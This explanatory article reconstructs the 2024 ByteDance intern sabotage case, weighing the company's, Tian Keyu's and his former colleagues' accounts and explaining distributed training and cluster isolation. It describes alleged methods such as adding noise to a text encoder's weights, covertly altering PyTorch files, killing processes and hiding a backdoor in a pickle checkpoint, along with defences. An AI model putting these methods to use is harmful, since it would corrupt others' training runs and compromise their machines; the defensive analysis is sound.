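# The ByteDance intern who sabotaged model training in 2024

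## The team, its shared cluster and how a large training run works

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for interfering with his own research group's model training, and sued him for 8 million yuan that November. A court found a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. ByteDance's appeal was still open in mid-October 2026. Tian admits that he stopped another intern's programs. Former colleagues also accuse him of secretly damaging two of the group's projects over several months, but no court has confirmed this, as far as published reports show.

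### The team and its interns

Tian worked in the commercialisation technology team, on the business side of ByteDance. When rumours spread in October 2024, the company stressed that he had never worked in its AI Lab and that its online services and commercial projects had not been harmed, as TechNode's Wu reported. The team also trained models that generate images and video, and published papers on them. Yuan Zehuan led the group and Jiang Yi ran its work on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses), according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

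Doctoral students on internships did much of the work. 虎嗅网's opinion essay *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) argues that this is because frontier research needs people who can produce papers, and the best candidates are often still doing their doctorates. According to the essay, these students did core research as interns and put the company's name on the results, and little besides the contract set them apart from staff in daily work. That last point is the columnist's judgment, though the papers are consistent with it. The LlamaGen paper lists the University of Hong Kong as the affiliation of four of its seven authors, and the Goku paper does so for five of its nineteen, including the first author in both cases. A doctoral student from that university led LlamaGen during an internship, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked into three of the people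 who have testified against Tian under their own names and found that two had studied for doctorates in Hong Kong and had interned at ByteDance.

Tian joined the group as an intern in 2021, while an undergraduate at Beihang University in Beijing. He kept the internship when he moved to Peking University for graduate study a year later, and by 2024 no intern in the group had been there longer. Before turning to image generation, he had worked on choosing training settings automatically and on reinforcement learning. Reports disagree about his degree. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) calls him a doctoral student, while the summary of Bloomberg's report describes him as finishing a master's in the summer of 2025.

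### Three projects and one supply of GPUs

Three of the group's projects, VAR, LlamaGen and Goku, are central to the case. VAR and LlamaGen, which both had Jiang Yi as project lead, generate images using autoregression, the method by which a language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. LlamaGen, described in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), turns an image into a grid of tokens and predicts them one at a time, row by row, with nearly the same architecture as Meta's language model Llama. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that row by row is the wrong order for an image, since every patch depends on its neighbours on all sides. VAR instead starts with a single token that stands for the whole image, predicts a somewhat finer map of tokens from it, and continues up to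 full resolution.

The two projects differed a good deal in scale. LlamaGen's models have from 111 million to 3.1 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the version that draws images from written descriptions has 775 million. That version needs a text encoder, a ready-made language model that converts a caption into numbers the image generator can use. The published LlamaGen uses FLAN-T5 XL. In March 2024 the project used fewer than 100 GPUs, the processors on which models train, according to the former colleagues' statement as reported in 钛媒体's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*. The published VAR has up to 2 billion parameters and draws images by category ("dog", "volcano"), not from written descriptions. In 2024 the group set up a project to add them, which Tian ran with more than 1,000 GPUs. The original VAR paper, which lists Tian first among its five authors, won a best paper award that December at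 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Goku generates video as well as images. Work on it began in April 2024, two months after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora. *Goku* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters and a training set of about 36 million captioned video clips and 160 million captioned images. The team used a different type of method from VAR's, mixing real footage with random noise and training the model to recover the footage from the noise. Former colleagues describe Goku as a team effort from the start, with no single researcher in charge of it as Tian was of the VAR extension. Infrastructure engineers from Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model division, joined to keep the training stable and make it faster.

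VAR and Goku drew on the same supply of GPUs. The former colleagues say the shares were roughly equal at first. Then in June the rival video company Kuaishou released its own generator, Kling. By then three teams inside ByteDance were building video models, and management decided to concentrate its effort. GPUs began to move to Goku, which also got newly rented ones first. LlamaGen was too small to matter much in the competition for GPUs. Accounts differ on whether the shift had anything to do with Tian's actions, and he says he was never short of GPUs.

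### One training step across many machines

Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, a little at a time. The program shows the model some examples, measures its error as a single number, the loss, and works out for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. The list of these rates is the gradient. In its simplest form one step of training is then

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

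The update subtracts the gradient because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, and training has to reduce the loss. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times.

Training a large model on one GPU would take far too long, so a training run uses hundreds or thousands of them. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, as used in ByteDance's system for training language models on more than 10,000 GPUs. The run consists of many processes, called workers, usually one per GPU. In the basic scheme, data parallelism, each worker holds a copy of the model and receives an equal share of the data. All the workers compute at once, then synchronise and update at the end of the step. MegaScale is ByteDance's production system, and the group's own cluster may have differed from it, but Goku borrowed MegaScale's methods for handling faults,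 so the mechanics are close enough for this explanation.

Each training step begins with the data loaders, the code on every worker that reads examples from storage and passes them to the GPU. PyTorch, the open-source library used for this kind of work, shuffles the examples, since a model trains badly on sorted ones, and divides them so that no two workers get the same ones. It does this without a central dispatcher. Each worker shuffles the full list for itself, but all of them start from the same random seed, the number that determines every choice a random procedure makes, so they all get the same order. With four workers, the first then takes positions 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second takes 2, 6, 10 and so on. PyTorch adds the number of the current pass through the data to a fixed seed, as 钛媒体 explains, so the order changes from one pass to the next but stays identical across workers.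 The fixed seed also helps with debugging. If something goes wrong at step 40,000, an engineer can feed the model the same examples in the same order and see whether it goes wrong again.

Each worker now computes a gradient from its own examples, and these gradients all differ. If the workers applied them separately, their copies of the model would drift apart. They therefore average them first, and everyone applies the result:

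shared gradient = (gradient of worker 1 + … + gradient of worker N) ÷ N

PyTorch handles this exchange automatically and starts sending parts of the gradient while it is still computing the rest, as *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes.

 The exchange has to happen at every step, the same paper notes, or the copies would stop matching.

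Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that when gradients are averaged, a corrupted gradient from a single machine can contaminate the update on every worker, and that the averaging then hides which machine it came from.

The workers cannot compute the average gradient until the last gradient arrives. If 999 workers need one second for a step and one worker needs three, the step takes three seconds and 999 GPUs are idle for two of them. Engineers call the slow worker a straggler, and Jiang and colleagues note that a single one slows down the entire job. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), which draws on five months of records from a ByteDance cluster, reports that faulty hardware is not always the cause. If a worker never joins the exchange, the others wait for it and the job hangs. A hung job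 writes nothing to its logs until a time limit expires, typically after 30 or 60 minutes.

An unusual batch of examples occasionally produces an enormous gradient, and one huge step can undo a lot of training. To prevent this, training programs use gradient clipping once the workers have a shared gradient. The program measures the gradient's overall length (its norm) and, if it exceeds a set limit, scales the gradient down to that limit without changing its direction. LlamaGen's limit was 1.0, so a gradient of length 4 would shrink to a quarter of its size. PyTorch's clipping function also returns the original length, which teams commonly log to monitor the run's health.

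The optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights. VAR and LlamaGen both used AdamW, a standard optimizer that is more elaborate than the simple formula above. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by a running measure of their usual size, so that weights with large and small gradients change at similar rates. With the settings in both papers, the average keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step, so a bad gradient keeps affecting the weights for a few dozen steps, though less at each one.

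Optimizers of this type also need about six times as much GPU memory as the weights, according to Wan and colleagues. For a large model, keeping a full copy on every GPU becomes wasteful or impossible. The Goku team split the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the workers in a group, so that each worker held one part and fetched the others when needed. The LlamaGen team did something similar for its larger models. Splitting the data this way makes the workers depend on one another even more, since none of them can run the model without pieces stored on other GPUs.

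After the update, the program logs the loss and the next step begins. The loss should fall gradually over days. A sudden jump is called a loss spike, and Ge and colleagues write that spikes can corrupt a model until it produces severe visual flaws or pure noise. Sometimes the arithmetic fails and the loss becomes "NaN", short for "not a number". Those faults show up in the log, but a silent error spoils the training without stopping it or raising an alarm.

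### Checkpoints, common software and shared storage

Runs on this scale stop often. On one ByteDance job with 1,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues counted 28 stretches of training in 10 days. Infrastructure faults ended some of them, and engineers ended others to change the training. Engineers can resume a run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Goku's checkpoints hold the optimizer's state and the state of the random procedures as well as the model's weights, all of which are needed for the run to continue as if it had never stopped. Ge and colleagues write that saving all this also helps with debugging, including tracing problems caused by "unintentional errors or malicious attacks".

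Saving a checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Goku model, which was spread over thousands of GPUs, held up training for less than four seconds. A crash can lose much more time. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, one of the intervals that Wan and colleagues cite, a crash just before the next save loses half an hour of work on every GPU, or 500 GPU-hours in a run on 1,000 of them. A checkpoint also preserves any errors already in the model. If a silent error began damaging the model two days ago, yesterday's checkpoint contains the damage too, and the team has to find an older one.

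The researchers wrote hardly any of the code described so far. Their own programs mostly define the model, the data and the settings. PyTorch supplies the code that divides the examples, the standard version of AdamW, the clipping function and the code that averages gradients. It uses a library from the chip maker NVIDIA to send data between GPUs. A job loads whichever copy of these libraries is installed on its machine or in its container. A container is a package of system files and software, commonly made with Docker, that gives a program the same surroundings wherever it runs. Two jobs that load the same installed copy run the same library code, even if the researchers' own programs differ, and a researcher who rereads only his own program will not notice a change to the library.

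The machines also had several users. Jiang and colleagues write that ByteDance's large clusters normally serve many training jobs at once. Such a cluster shares storage as well as GPUs, which is hard to avoid because a checkpoint of a large language model often takes up terabytes and video collections are also large. Researchers also save intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. The LlamaGen team, for example, converted ten differently cropped versions of each training image into tokens before training began, and the training runs then read the stored tokens.

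If every member of a group kept private copies of such files, the storage would fill up with duplicates. 虎嗅网 reports that, according to the former colleagues, their group avoided this by letting members read and write files in one another's directories, which saved several terabytes of copying at a time. Isolation, the technical barriers that stop one user from changing another's files and jobs, was therefore weak within the group.

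## What ByteDance, the intern and his former colleagues say happened

The case became public through an anonymous rumour in October 2024, two months after ByteDance dismissed Tian. ByteDance responded within days and sent its staff a more detailed notice in November. Tian gave his account in October 2026, and former colleagues contradicted him within a day.

### The rumour of October 2024 and ByteDance's answer

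In mid-October 2024, messages spread through Chinese chat groups about an intern who had attacked the training of ByteDance's large models. They put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and 上千万美元 (roughly ten million US dollars or more), in the wording quoted by 凤凰网科技. English-language reports gave different amounts. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, reported online claims of tens of millions of dollars. The headline of a Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), said the intern had caused $10 million in damage, although ByteDance had by then been disputing the figure for two days. Futurism mentions a version in which the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs and gone to jail.

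None of these reports shows how either number was calculated. The count of 8,000 GPUs looks high for this group, because VAR's extension and Goku together began with perhaps a quarter of that, although Goku's share grew over the summer.

An anonymous post dated 18 October named Tian and accused him of changing the PyTorch code on the cluster, including the random seeds, optimizers and data loaders. The writers also said he had killed processes at random in jobs running on several machines, hidden a login backdoor in checkpoints and altered colleagues' model weights. They said the sabotage lasted two months and harmed nearly 30 people. They offered to identify themselves if necessary, but did not do so then.

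Two years later, the former colleagues repeated most of these claims in their statement, adding code excerpts and names. The technical allegations therefore predate Tian's company, so nobody can have invented them to scare off its investors. The post still can't be counted as a second, independent source, because the same people may have written both texts.

ByteDance responded to the rumours on 19 October on Toutiao, its own news platform. It confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the model training of a research project and said it had dismissed him in August. It said that its main large models were not affected and that the rumoured figures were seriously exaggerated. It also said it had reported the intern to an industry alliance and to his university, which it left to decide any further punishment.

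ByteDance had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, and it rejected others' figures without giving its own. Some readers did not believe the company. Futurism reports that one commenter under the Toutiao post argued that an intern who had done what the rumours claimed would have gone to prison long ago. Another, who seemed to Futurism to know about the matter, replied that someone had deliberately sabotaged training with malicious code. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but while ByteDance disputed the size of the damage and which models were affected, it never disputed that the interference took place.

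### The disciplinary notice of November 2024

On 5 November ByteDance's committee for corporate discipline and professional ethics sent all staff a notice about the case, the most exact account the company has given. It was the committee's fourth notice of the year, according to 字母榜's comparison of the competing accounts, *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). ByteDance said in the notice, as quoted by 虎嗅网, that Tian had "maliciously attacked" the team's research training jobs between June and July by writing and altering code, and had wasted resources. It said he had acted out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared out resources. ByteDance added that it had informed his university and two business associations that deal with fraud and integrity.

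ByteDance wrote the notice after its security staff had questioned Tian, and it could consult login records and code histories that no outsider has seen. In October it had wanted the public to think the damage was modest, but after it sued Tian later in November, a larger loss would help its case. The notice appeared between these events and gives no estimate of the loss, which makes it less suspect than if it had included a figure, but also less useful.

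The notice is unclear about whether the attack was on one research project or several, which later became important. The Chinese phrase for "research project" could mean either, because Chinese nouns have no plural ending, and ByteDance named neither LlamaGen nor Goku.

Since then the company has said very little. It declined to comment on its lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). It did not answer questions about the dismissal when Bloomberg wrote about Tian in October 2026, and a few days later it did not respond to 凤凰网科技 about the colleagues' new allegations.

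### Tian's account

Tian spoke first to Bloomberg, for a report mainly about his new company, which had raised nearly $30 million. 凤凰网科技 summarised the report on 8 October 2026. Tian said he had shut down another intern's programs to free computing resources for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong and called it a "vigilante act".

Tian told the story at length on the Chinese podcast *elsewhere* (别处发生), in an episode released late on 12 October. According to him, an intern he calls "A" joined the group in 2024 and first used GPUs that others were entitled to, then began stopping their programs. A mostly targeted quieter colleagues and never stopped Tian's programs. The group complained to its supervisor, he said, but nothing changed. Tian then had GPT write a program that could freeze or stop A's jobs, so that A's excess GPUs would go back to the others. He said he started it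 manually about five times in about ten days.

Tian rejects the usual Chinese name for the case, 投毒 ("poisoning"). In machine learning the word usually means secretly corrupting the data or the model, and he says he only stopped programs. He concedes that he harmed A's experiments and wasted other people's time, but says he "absolutely never touched" anyone else's experiments. He denied that the episode had gone on for two months, but added that it was continuous in a way, though not day and night as the rumours claimed.

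His admission is credible because it harms him. His claims about the limits of what he did have much weaker support. He was building a company with investors' money while an appeal against him was pending, so he had good reason to admit as little as possible. According to press reports of the interview, he produced no copy of the program, no dates and no job records. At the host's request, he swore that he was telling the truth and wished failure on his own research career if he was not, but nobody can check such an oath. He did describe one possible witness to the grievance, a colleague who sat in the office one evening without submitting any jobs because, he said, A would only shut them down. None of the reports quotes that colleague.

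Former team members also contradict Tian about his permissions. Tian says that A had administrator rights and that he himself had none and could only get into A's programs. LatePost's *还原田柯宇事件* (2026), a reconstruction by a Chinese business news outlet, lists Tian among the people who could stop other members' jobs after talking to them. If that is right, he was allowed to stop jobs that were in the way and could do so openly, which makes it harder to understand why he would need a special program.

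According to 虎嗅网, Tian claimed in a screenshot that circulated in WeChat groups in October 2024 that he had left ByteDance after finishing his paper, and that someone else had taken the opportunity to exploit a loophole, change the code and blame him. People inside ByteDance said at the time that he had repeatedly denied the sabotage and had reported to the police that he was being slandered. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* reports that he also publicly blamed another intern in technical forums.

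On the podcast, Tian said he had blamed nobody and had never denied what he did. He also gave a different explanation of the visit to the police, saying that ByteDance had asked him who was behind the posts about the case, and that he did not know and hoped the police could find out. He said he had cleared the visit with the company first.

Neither version is well documented. No report mentions anyone authenticating the screenshot, and the ByteDance insiders are anonymous. Tian says that at the end of July 2024 he explained the whole story in a large meeting on Feishu, ByteDance's office software, and apologised to everyone present. People who attended could confirm or refute this, but the reports quote none of them. The former colleagues say they found the suspicious files in his directory only on 31 July, so a full confession in July would have to fall on that day or just before it.

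### The colleagues' statement

Former team members answered the podcast in less than 13 hours, according to 虎嗅网. They posted a text of more than 10,000 Chinese characters, with an English version, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The title describes it as a victims' statement and a collection of evidence about a "model training attack". 虎嗅网's opinion essay dates the text to the day of the podcast, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026) dates it to the day after. If the podcast came out late in the evening, the later date must be right.

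The colleagues describe nearly five months of tampering. In March 2024, they say, Tian damaged the text encoder that the image generator LlamaGen used to read captions. LlamaGen would not train properly until its author downloaded a fresh copy of the encoder, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time. By their account, the tampering gradually moved to Goku after ByteDance started that project in April, and it lasted until the end of July. They say he changed the PyTorch files installed on the cluster, made single processes drop out of large jobs and left himself a hidden way to run commands, all while attending the meetings in which the team looked for the fault.

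They also allege that when Tian gave colleagues a demo of the VAR extension to test, it was really running PixArt, an open-source image generator, with the word "City" added to every request to hide the resemblance. No court is known to have examined this allegation, and Tian has not answered it in any published report.

The colleagues show more evidence than anyone else in the dispute. They reproduce what they present as a record from ByteDance's internal code archive of Tian submitting code in March 2024 that mixes random noise into the encoder's weights. They also print the altered PyTorch code that a team member found on 30 July and list the files found the next day, including kill.py and raw_adamw.py. All of this comes from systems that only ByteDance can access, so outsiders can judge whether the code would do what the colleagues say, but not whether the excerpts are genuine or complete.

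The claim that the tampering began so early depends on the March record. If genuine, the record shows that Tian wrote such code, but not that LlamaGen's training loaded the damaged encoder. The colleagues infer that it did because the model failed to train and a clean copy of the encoder fixed the problem. This inference is reasonable, but they drew it months later, when they already had a culprit, and nobody had investigated the fault when it occurred.

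The former colleagues who signed the account openly take sides. They lost months of work, regard the podcast as an attempt to whitewash the affair, and urge investors and business partners to check Tian's record before giving him money. Tian accuses a member of the group of bullying and its supervisor of ignoring it, so people who worked there also have their own reputations to defend. Signing the account makes it more credible, because anyone in China who publishes accusations like these under a real name can expect a lawsuit if they are false. 凤凰网科技 also writes that the witnesses it names accept responsibility for the truth of the text.

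Reports differ on the number of witnesses. 凤凰网科技 lists three, all from the Goku team, one of whom ran the project's data work. 虎嗅网, publishing half an hour later, counts five. So does 字母榜, which describes them as two joint first authors of Goku, LlamaGen's first author and interns from the same period. No outlet explains the difference, but 凤凰网科技 describes a document circulating in small groups, so it may have seen an earlier copy with fewer names. 凤凰网科技 also found a ByteDance employee telling much the same story on social media.

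On 16 October, 字母榜 noted that none of the five people named at the foot of the web page had yet spoken publicly about the matter. A week later, LatePost had interviewed several researchers from the projects under their own names, including LlamaGen's first author, as well as people close to ByteDance's handling of the case. They describe months of unexplained failures in Goku's training and a search that at times involved about a hundred people. The interviews are stronger evidence than the names alone, and they make it hard to doubt that the people who trained the models stand behind the accusation. But these researchers are still one side of the dispute, and largely the same people the page named.

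### Altered weights or altered features

The press reports also disagree about what Tian allegedly damaged in March. 快科技, 字母榜 and two of the articles on 虎嗅网 say that he added noise to the text encoder's weights. *双面田柯宇*, which 虎嗅网 republished from the newsletter Z Finance, says that he altered the text features instead. These are lists of numbers that the encoder computes from the captions, and a project can store them in advance to save time.

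Damaged weights and damaged features would have had a similar effect on LlamaGen, because the image generator would have received numbers that no longer matched the captions. A fresh copy of the encoder repairs damaged weights, but stored features stay wrong until someone recomputes them. By most accounts a fresh download solved the problem, which fits the weights better. 虎嗅网 writes that LlamaGen used features supplied by Tian, and that the noise went into the weights of the model that produced them. An encoder with damaged weights produces damaged features, so both versions could describe the same act.

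The reports identify the damaged file as flan-t5-xxl, while the published LlamaGen paper names FLAN-T5 XL, a smaller model of the same family. None of the reports mentions this further mismatch. The team may have changed encoders between March and the paper's publication, which someone with access to the original files could quickly check.

The reading in 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* is less well supported than the other. The article contains details that the other reports lack, such as the number of the machine with the altered code and the minute at which an engineer found it. It also attributes the finding about Tian's discontent over resources to ByteDance's public statement of October 2024, whereas the other reports quote it from the November notice. *双面田柯宇* warns that its timeline rests on one side's account. It is safer to wait for a second source before relying on details that appear only there.

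The accounts also differ slightly on how long the tampering lasted, but only because of rounding. 凤凰网科技 reports four months, 虎嗅网 nearly five, and 字母榜 four or five. *双面田柯宇* dates the start of LlamaGen's trouble to the middle of March, about four and a half months before the end of July.

### The accounts compared

| Account | Duration | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, notice of November 2024 | June to July 2024 | The team's research training jobs, with no project named | Writing and altering code |
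| Tian, October 2026 | About five times in about ten days | One other intern's jobs | Starting a GPT-written program by hand to freeze or stop them |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | LlamaGen, then mainly Goku | Damaging a text encoder, changing PyTorch files on the cluster, killing processes |

Most commentators have focused on how long the interference lasted. 字母榜 points out that Tian dismisses "two months" as a rumour, although ByteDance's own notice gives June to July. The point is fair, but the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because ByteDance did not say on how many days Tian acted. Five interventions in ten days around the end of June would fit its wording. They would not fit the account of his colleagues, who describe repeated tampering from spring to late summer.

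The record of failures doesn't show which account is right. LatePost's interviewees date the first unexplained interruptions of Goku to May, earlier than the period in ByteDance's notice. But large training runs often fail without sabotage, as ByteDance's engineers have documented, and some of the May failures may have had ordinary causes. Only login records and code histories can show when the tampering started.

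Tian and his former colleagues may disagree about whom he targeted partly because he describes whose jobs he meant to stop, while they describe who was harmed. Goku was a team project, so interfering with any Goku run would have harmed more than one person, whatever he intended. Tian partly concedes this when he says that he wasted everyone's time. The LlamaGen allegation cannot be explained in the same way, because the question is whether he did it at all. It concerns a damaged file rather than a stopped job, on a different project months earlier.

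The method matters most because the owner of a stopped job can see that it has stopped and restart it, while a job using altered library code can keep running and produce bad results. Tian admits to using a program that stopped jobs but denies altering library code. ByteDance had already written in 2024 of "altering" code (篡改), a word that implies tampering with something that already exists, and Tian describes no such tampering. The company's notice did not specify which code was involved, so it does not confirm the colleagues' list. Still, two accounts contradict Tian's on this point, and one comes from the company that holds the server records.

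As far as outsiders can tell, the court has not resolved the differences between the three accounts. It found a breach of contract, which fits all three, since an intern would presumably breach his contract just by secretly stopping a colleague's jobs. Bloomberg has seen the ruling, but the text is not public.

Tian did not publicly answer his former colleagues' statement for the first ten days after they published it. DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026) and other outlets noted his silence. LatePost then put the specific accusations to him for its article of 23 October. He replied that the court was hearing his appeal behind closed doors at ByteDance's request, and that he could not discuss many of the details without legal risk. The restriction may well be real, but he had talked about the same events on a podcast less than two weeks earlier, while the appeal was pending. Plainly denying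 that he ever changed a PyTorch file would have revealed no more than he had said there.

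## How an intern could reach other people's training jobs

Tian and his former colleagues disagree about nearly everything he did, but both describe a cluster on which one intern could interfere with another's work. The colleagues say that to interfere he used shared storage, logins on other people's machines, administrator rights, software he could change with those rights, and model files that can run code when loaded. Research groups often leave such routes open because they make daily work easier, and members can use them without breaking into anything.

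Security specialists call this an insider threat. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), written for the US standards agency NIST, covers the large clusters that laboratories use for simulations and for training models. It distinguishes insiders who do damage by accident from those who do it on purpose, for example by uploading malicious code. The guidance is voluntary and was not meant for Chinese companies, but it appeared in February 2024, a month before the alleged tampering began, so it gives a fair idea of what specialists already knew.

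### Storage that the whole group could write to

The colleagues say Tian was able to damage LlamaGen's text encoder because group members could write to one another's directories. Months later, they found altered weights in the copy of flan-t5-xxl in a shared directory, according to 快科技. Whoever changed that file didn't need access to LlamaGen's code or its running jobs. The altered weights were still the right kind of numbers, so the training program loaded the file as usual and kept running.

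虎嗅网 describes another alleged use of the storage, in which programs on different machines passed hidden commands to each other through temporary files. This claim needs a second source. If it is true, permission to write a file was in effect permission to run commands on somebody else's machine.

Letting colleagues read one another's files avoids the need for duplicate copies. They could also change those files, probably because this was convenient. Someone with write access can replace a broken file or finish a half-processed dataset while its owner is asleep, and the simplest permission setting gives everyone in a group the same access.

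Write access usually includes the power to delete. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing who was sentenced to prison for erasing 89 terabytes of an employer's models and training data to free server space for personal use. Such losses can be permanent because, as Guo and colleagues note, operators of large clusters often don't back up users' data. They mention read-only files as one protection against accidental deletion.

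The obvious barrier is to give each project separate storage that only its members can write to. Other projects can read whatever those members choose to publish. This uses hardly any more disk space than the group's arrangement did, since everyone still reads the same copy.

However, separate storage might not have protected LlamaGen. If Tian was one of the people responsible for the shared encoder, almost any permission system would still have let him change it.

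A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of characters, a fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit in the file changes. Guo and colleagues recommend hashing files at the start and comparing the result later. The encoder was a public model, so its users could have checked the group's copy against the original without trusting anyone in the group.

According to 字母榜's summary of the colleagues' statement, the code mixed random noise into the weights and then rescaled them so that their overall size was the same as before. The fingerprint would have caught this change, which a check of overall size alone would have missed.

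虎嗅网 also reports that when LlamaGen's first author downloaded a fresh encoder, he bypassed the shared storage and locked the permissions on the new copy. If so, he took roughly the right precaution without knowing he needed one.

### Logins on other people's machines

Logging in to a machine gives more direct access than a shared file. The colleagues say they found altered PyTorch code on a machine that only Tian and its owner had logged in to. 虎嗅网 writes that Tian exceeded his authority by logging in, while 凤凰网科技 reports the login without calling it forbidden. Whether he had permission matters much less for judging the cluster's security than for judging his conduct, because he was evidently able to log in either way.

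Teams have legitimate reasons to give colleagues access to their machines. A job can hang overnight, leaving hundreds of GPUs idle until someone checks the machine responsible. During the worst weeks of Goku's trouble, according to 字母榜, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. Such a rota only works if many people can log in to machines that are not their own.

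Even Tian's own version, the mildest one, implies weak isolation between interns' jobs. He says that he had no administrator rights, yet he got into A's program and froze or stopped it. On Linux, which such clusters normally use, an ordinary user can stop only programs running under his own account. So either the two interns' jobs ran under the same account, or A's program depended on something that Tian could change, or the system that hands out GPUs allowed him to stop other people's jobs. The last possibility fits LatePost's report that he was among those who could do this, but no published source establishes which explanation is correct.

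Separate accounts would prevent users from accessing each other's programs. Many scientific clusters also block users from logging in to a machine unless one of their own jobs is running there. The night shift can still get access through a special account that works only during the shift and records who used it. Under this arrangement, Tian could still have logged in to a Goku machine if he was helping to look for the fault, but not at any other time.

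### Administrator rights

According to 字母榜, the colleagues describe an installation script that used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files already on the system, then restored each file's previous modification date, owner and permissions. This is the most serious allegation about access. An ordinary user can't overwrite system software or assign a file to a different owner, so if the script worked as they say, whoever ran it had full control of the machine.

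This seems to contradict Tian, who says that A had administrator rights and he did not. But the two sides may mean different kinds of administrator rights. An administrator of the system that assigns GPUs can stop anyone's job, while an administrator of a single machine can change its software. Many researchers have full control of the machine or container they work in but no special rights on the cluster as a whole. Tian could therefore have lacked A's rights, as he says, and still have been able to replace PyTorch on a colleague's machine. A list of users' permissions from the summer of 2024 would settle the point, but nobody has published one.

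Administrator rights also weaken the barriers around storage. Guo and colleagues explain that most cluster file systems rely on each connected machine's operating system to enforce permissions and do not check users themselves. Someone who controls that operating system can pose as any user, including the owner of another project's files. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, an administrator on one machine may in effect be an administrator on all of them. Carefully set up project folders may therefore provide very little protection if every researcher has administrator rights.

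Encryption with a separate key for each user or group can limit this, because an administrator without the key cannot read the files. It offers less protection against sabotage, since a training job has to decrypt its data to use it, and the altered software is already running by then.

Researchers get these rights because they keep changing their tools. Guo and colleagues write that users often know best how to tune their programs to a cluster's unusual hardware, and that they regularly modify and recompile those programs. If each change needed an administrator, researchers would have to wait, perhaps while expensive GPUs sat idle. Nobody has much reason to take the rights away once a researcher has them.

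Temporary rights are the usual compromise. The researcher names the machine and the reason, a colleague approves the request, and the rights expire after about an hour. A separate system, which the researcher cannot edit, records the session. This would not stop someone who lies about the reason, but it would leave a record that they could not remove by backdating a file.

Guo and colleagues describe stricter controls on the servers that manage the whole cluster. Administrators reach them through a guarded gateway machine or a private connection with its own login, and even fewer people can access the system that distributes software settings. The allegations by the intern's colleagues instead concern the machines researchers used every day, where many more people legitimately need to change things.

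### Software that people could change after installation

The altered PyTorch code was in a Docker container. In the usual setup, a container can be changed from inside while it runs, even though it is meant to give a program fixed surroundings. These changes don't affect the image, which is the template from which a machine starts containers. The image also keeps the same fingerprint, which two people can use to confirm that they are using the same image. A container that runs for weeks can end up quite different from its image.

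The reports of the discovery mention only one machine. This suggests that somebody changed the software after installation, because a tampered shared image would have put the same code on every machine that used it. The inference is tentative because the reports do not cover how the group built or distributed its images, or how many other machines the team examined.

Containers can also make tampering harder to see because, as Guo and colleagues point out, some security tools cannot look inside them. Researchers like to keep a container running and add things to it, since installing a library takes seconds, while building and distributing a new image takes much longer.

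A stricter group would make the image read-only and check its fingerprint whenever a job starts. The job could still write its logs and checkpoints to a separate folder, but it could not change PyTorch. Someone with full control of the machine might get around this, so these measures work best together with limits on administrator rights. Guo and colleagues recommend restarting the machines between jobs and checking that critical files have not changed. They also describe regularly comparing every machine's settings with a central record.

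On a long project, these checks would happen often. The ByteDance job that ran in 28 stretches over 10 days would have been checked 28 times. An altered library would then have stayed in place for hours or days, but according to the colleagues, Goku's trouble lasted for months.

The check has to compare the contents of the files. Guo and colleagues mention that operators can also monitor metadata, such as a file's owner and modification date, but the script that the colleagues describe restored both. The correct fingerprints and the checking program must also be kept where the people under suspicion cannot reach them. Otherwise an administrator could replace the library and its fingerprint together.

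None of this determines who writes the image. If any member can add code to it without review, a malicious change gets a valid fingerprint like any other. The March record from ByteDance's code archive, if genuine, illustrates the problem, since Tian seems to have submitted the noise-adding code through the ordinary channel. A required reviewer might have asked why it added noise to a text encoder. No report says whether the group required review.

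### Model files that can run code

Loading a checkpoint can run code, even though the file looks like a long list of numbers. For years PyTorch by default loaded checkpoints with pickle, a tool included with the programming language Python. Pickle saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file runs those instructions, which can call almost any function on the machine. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, calls this "inherently unsafe".

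The colleagues allege that Tian hid a login backdoor in a checkpoint so that later attacks could start automatically. The anonymous post of October 2024 contained a similar claim. With such a file, an attacker who could write to the group's shared storage would not need to be able to log in to a colleague's machine. When the colleague loaded the file, the hidden code would run on that machine with the colleague's permissions.

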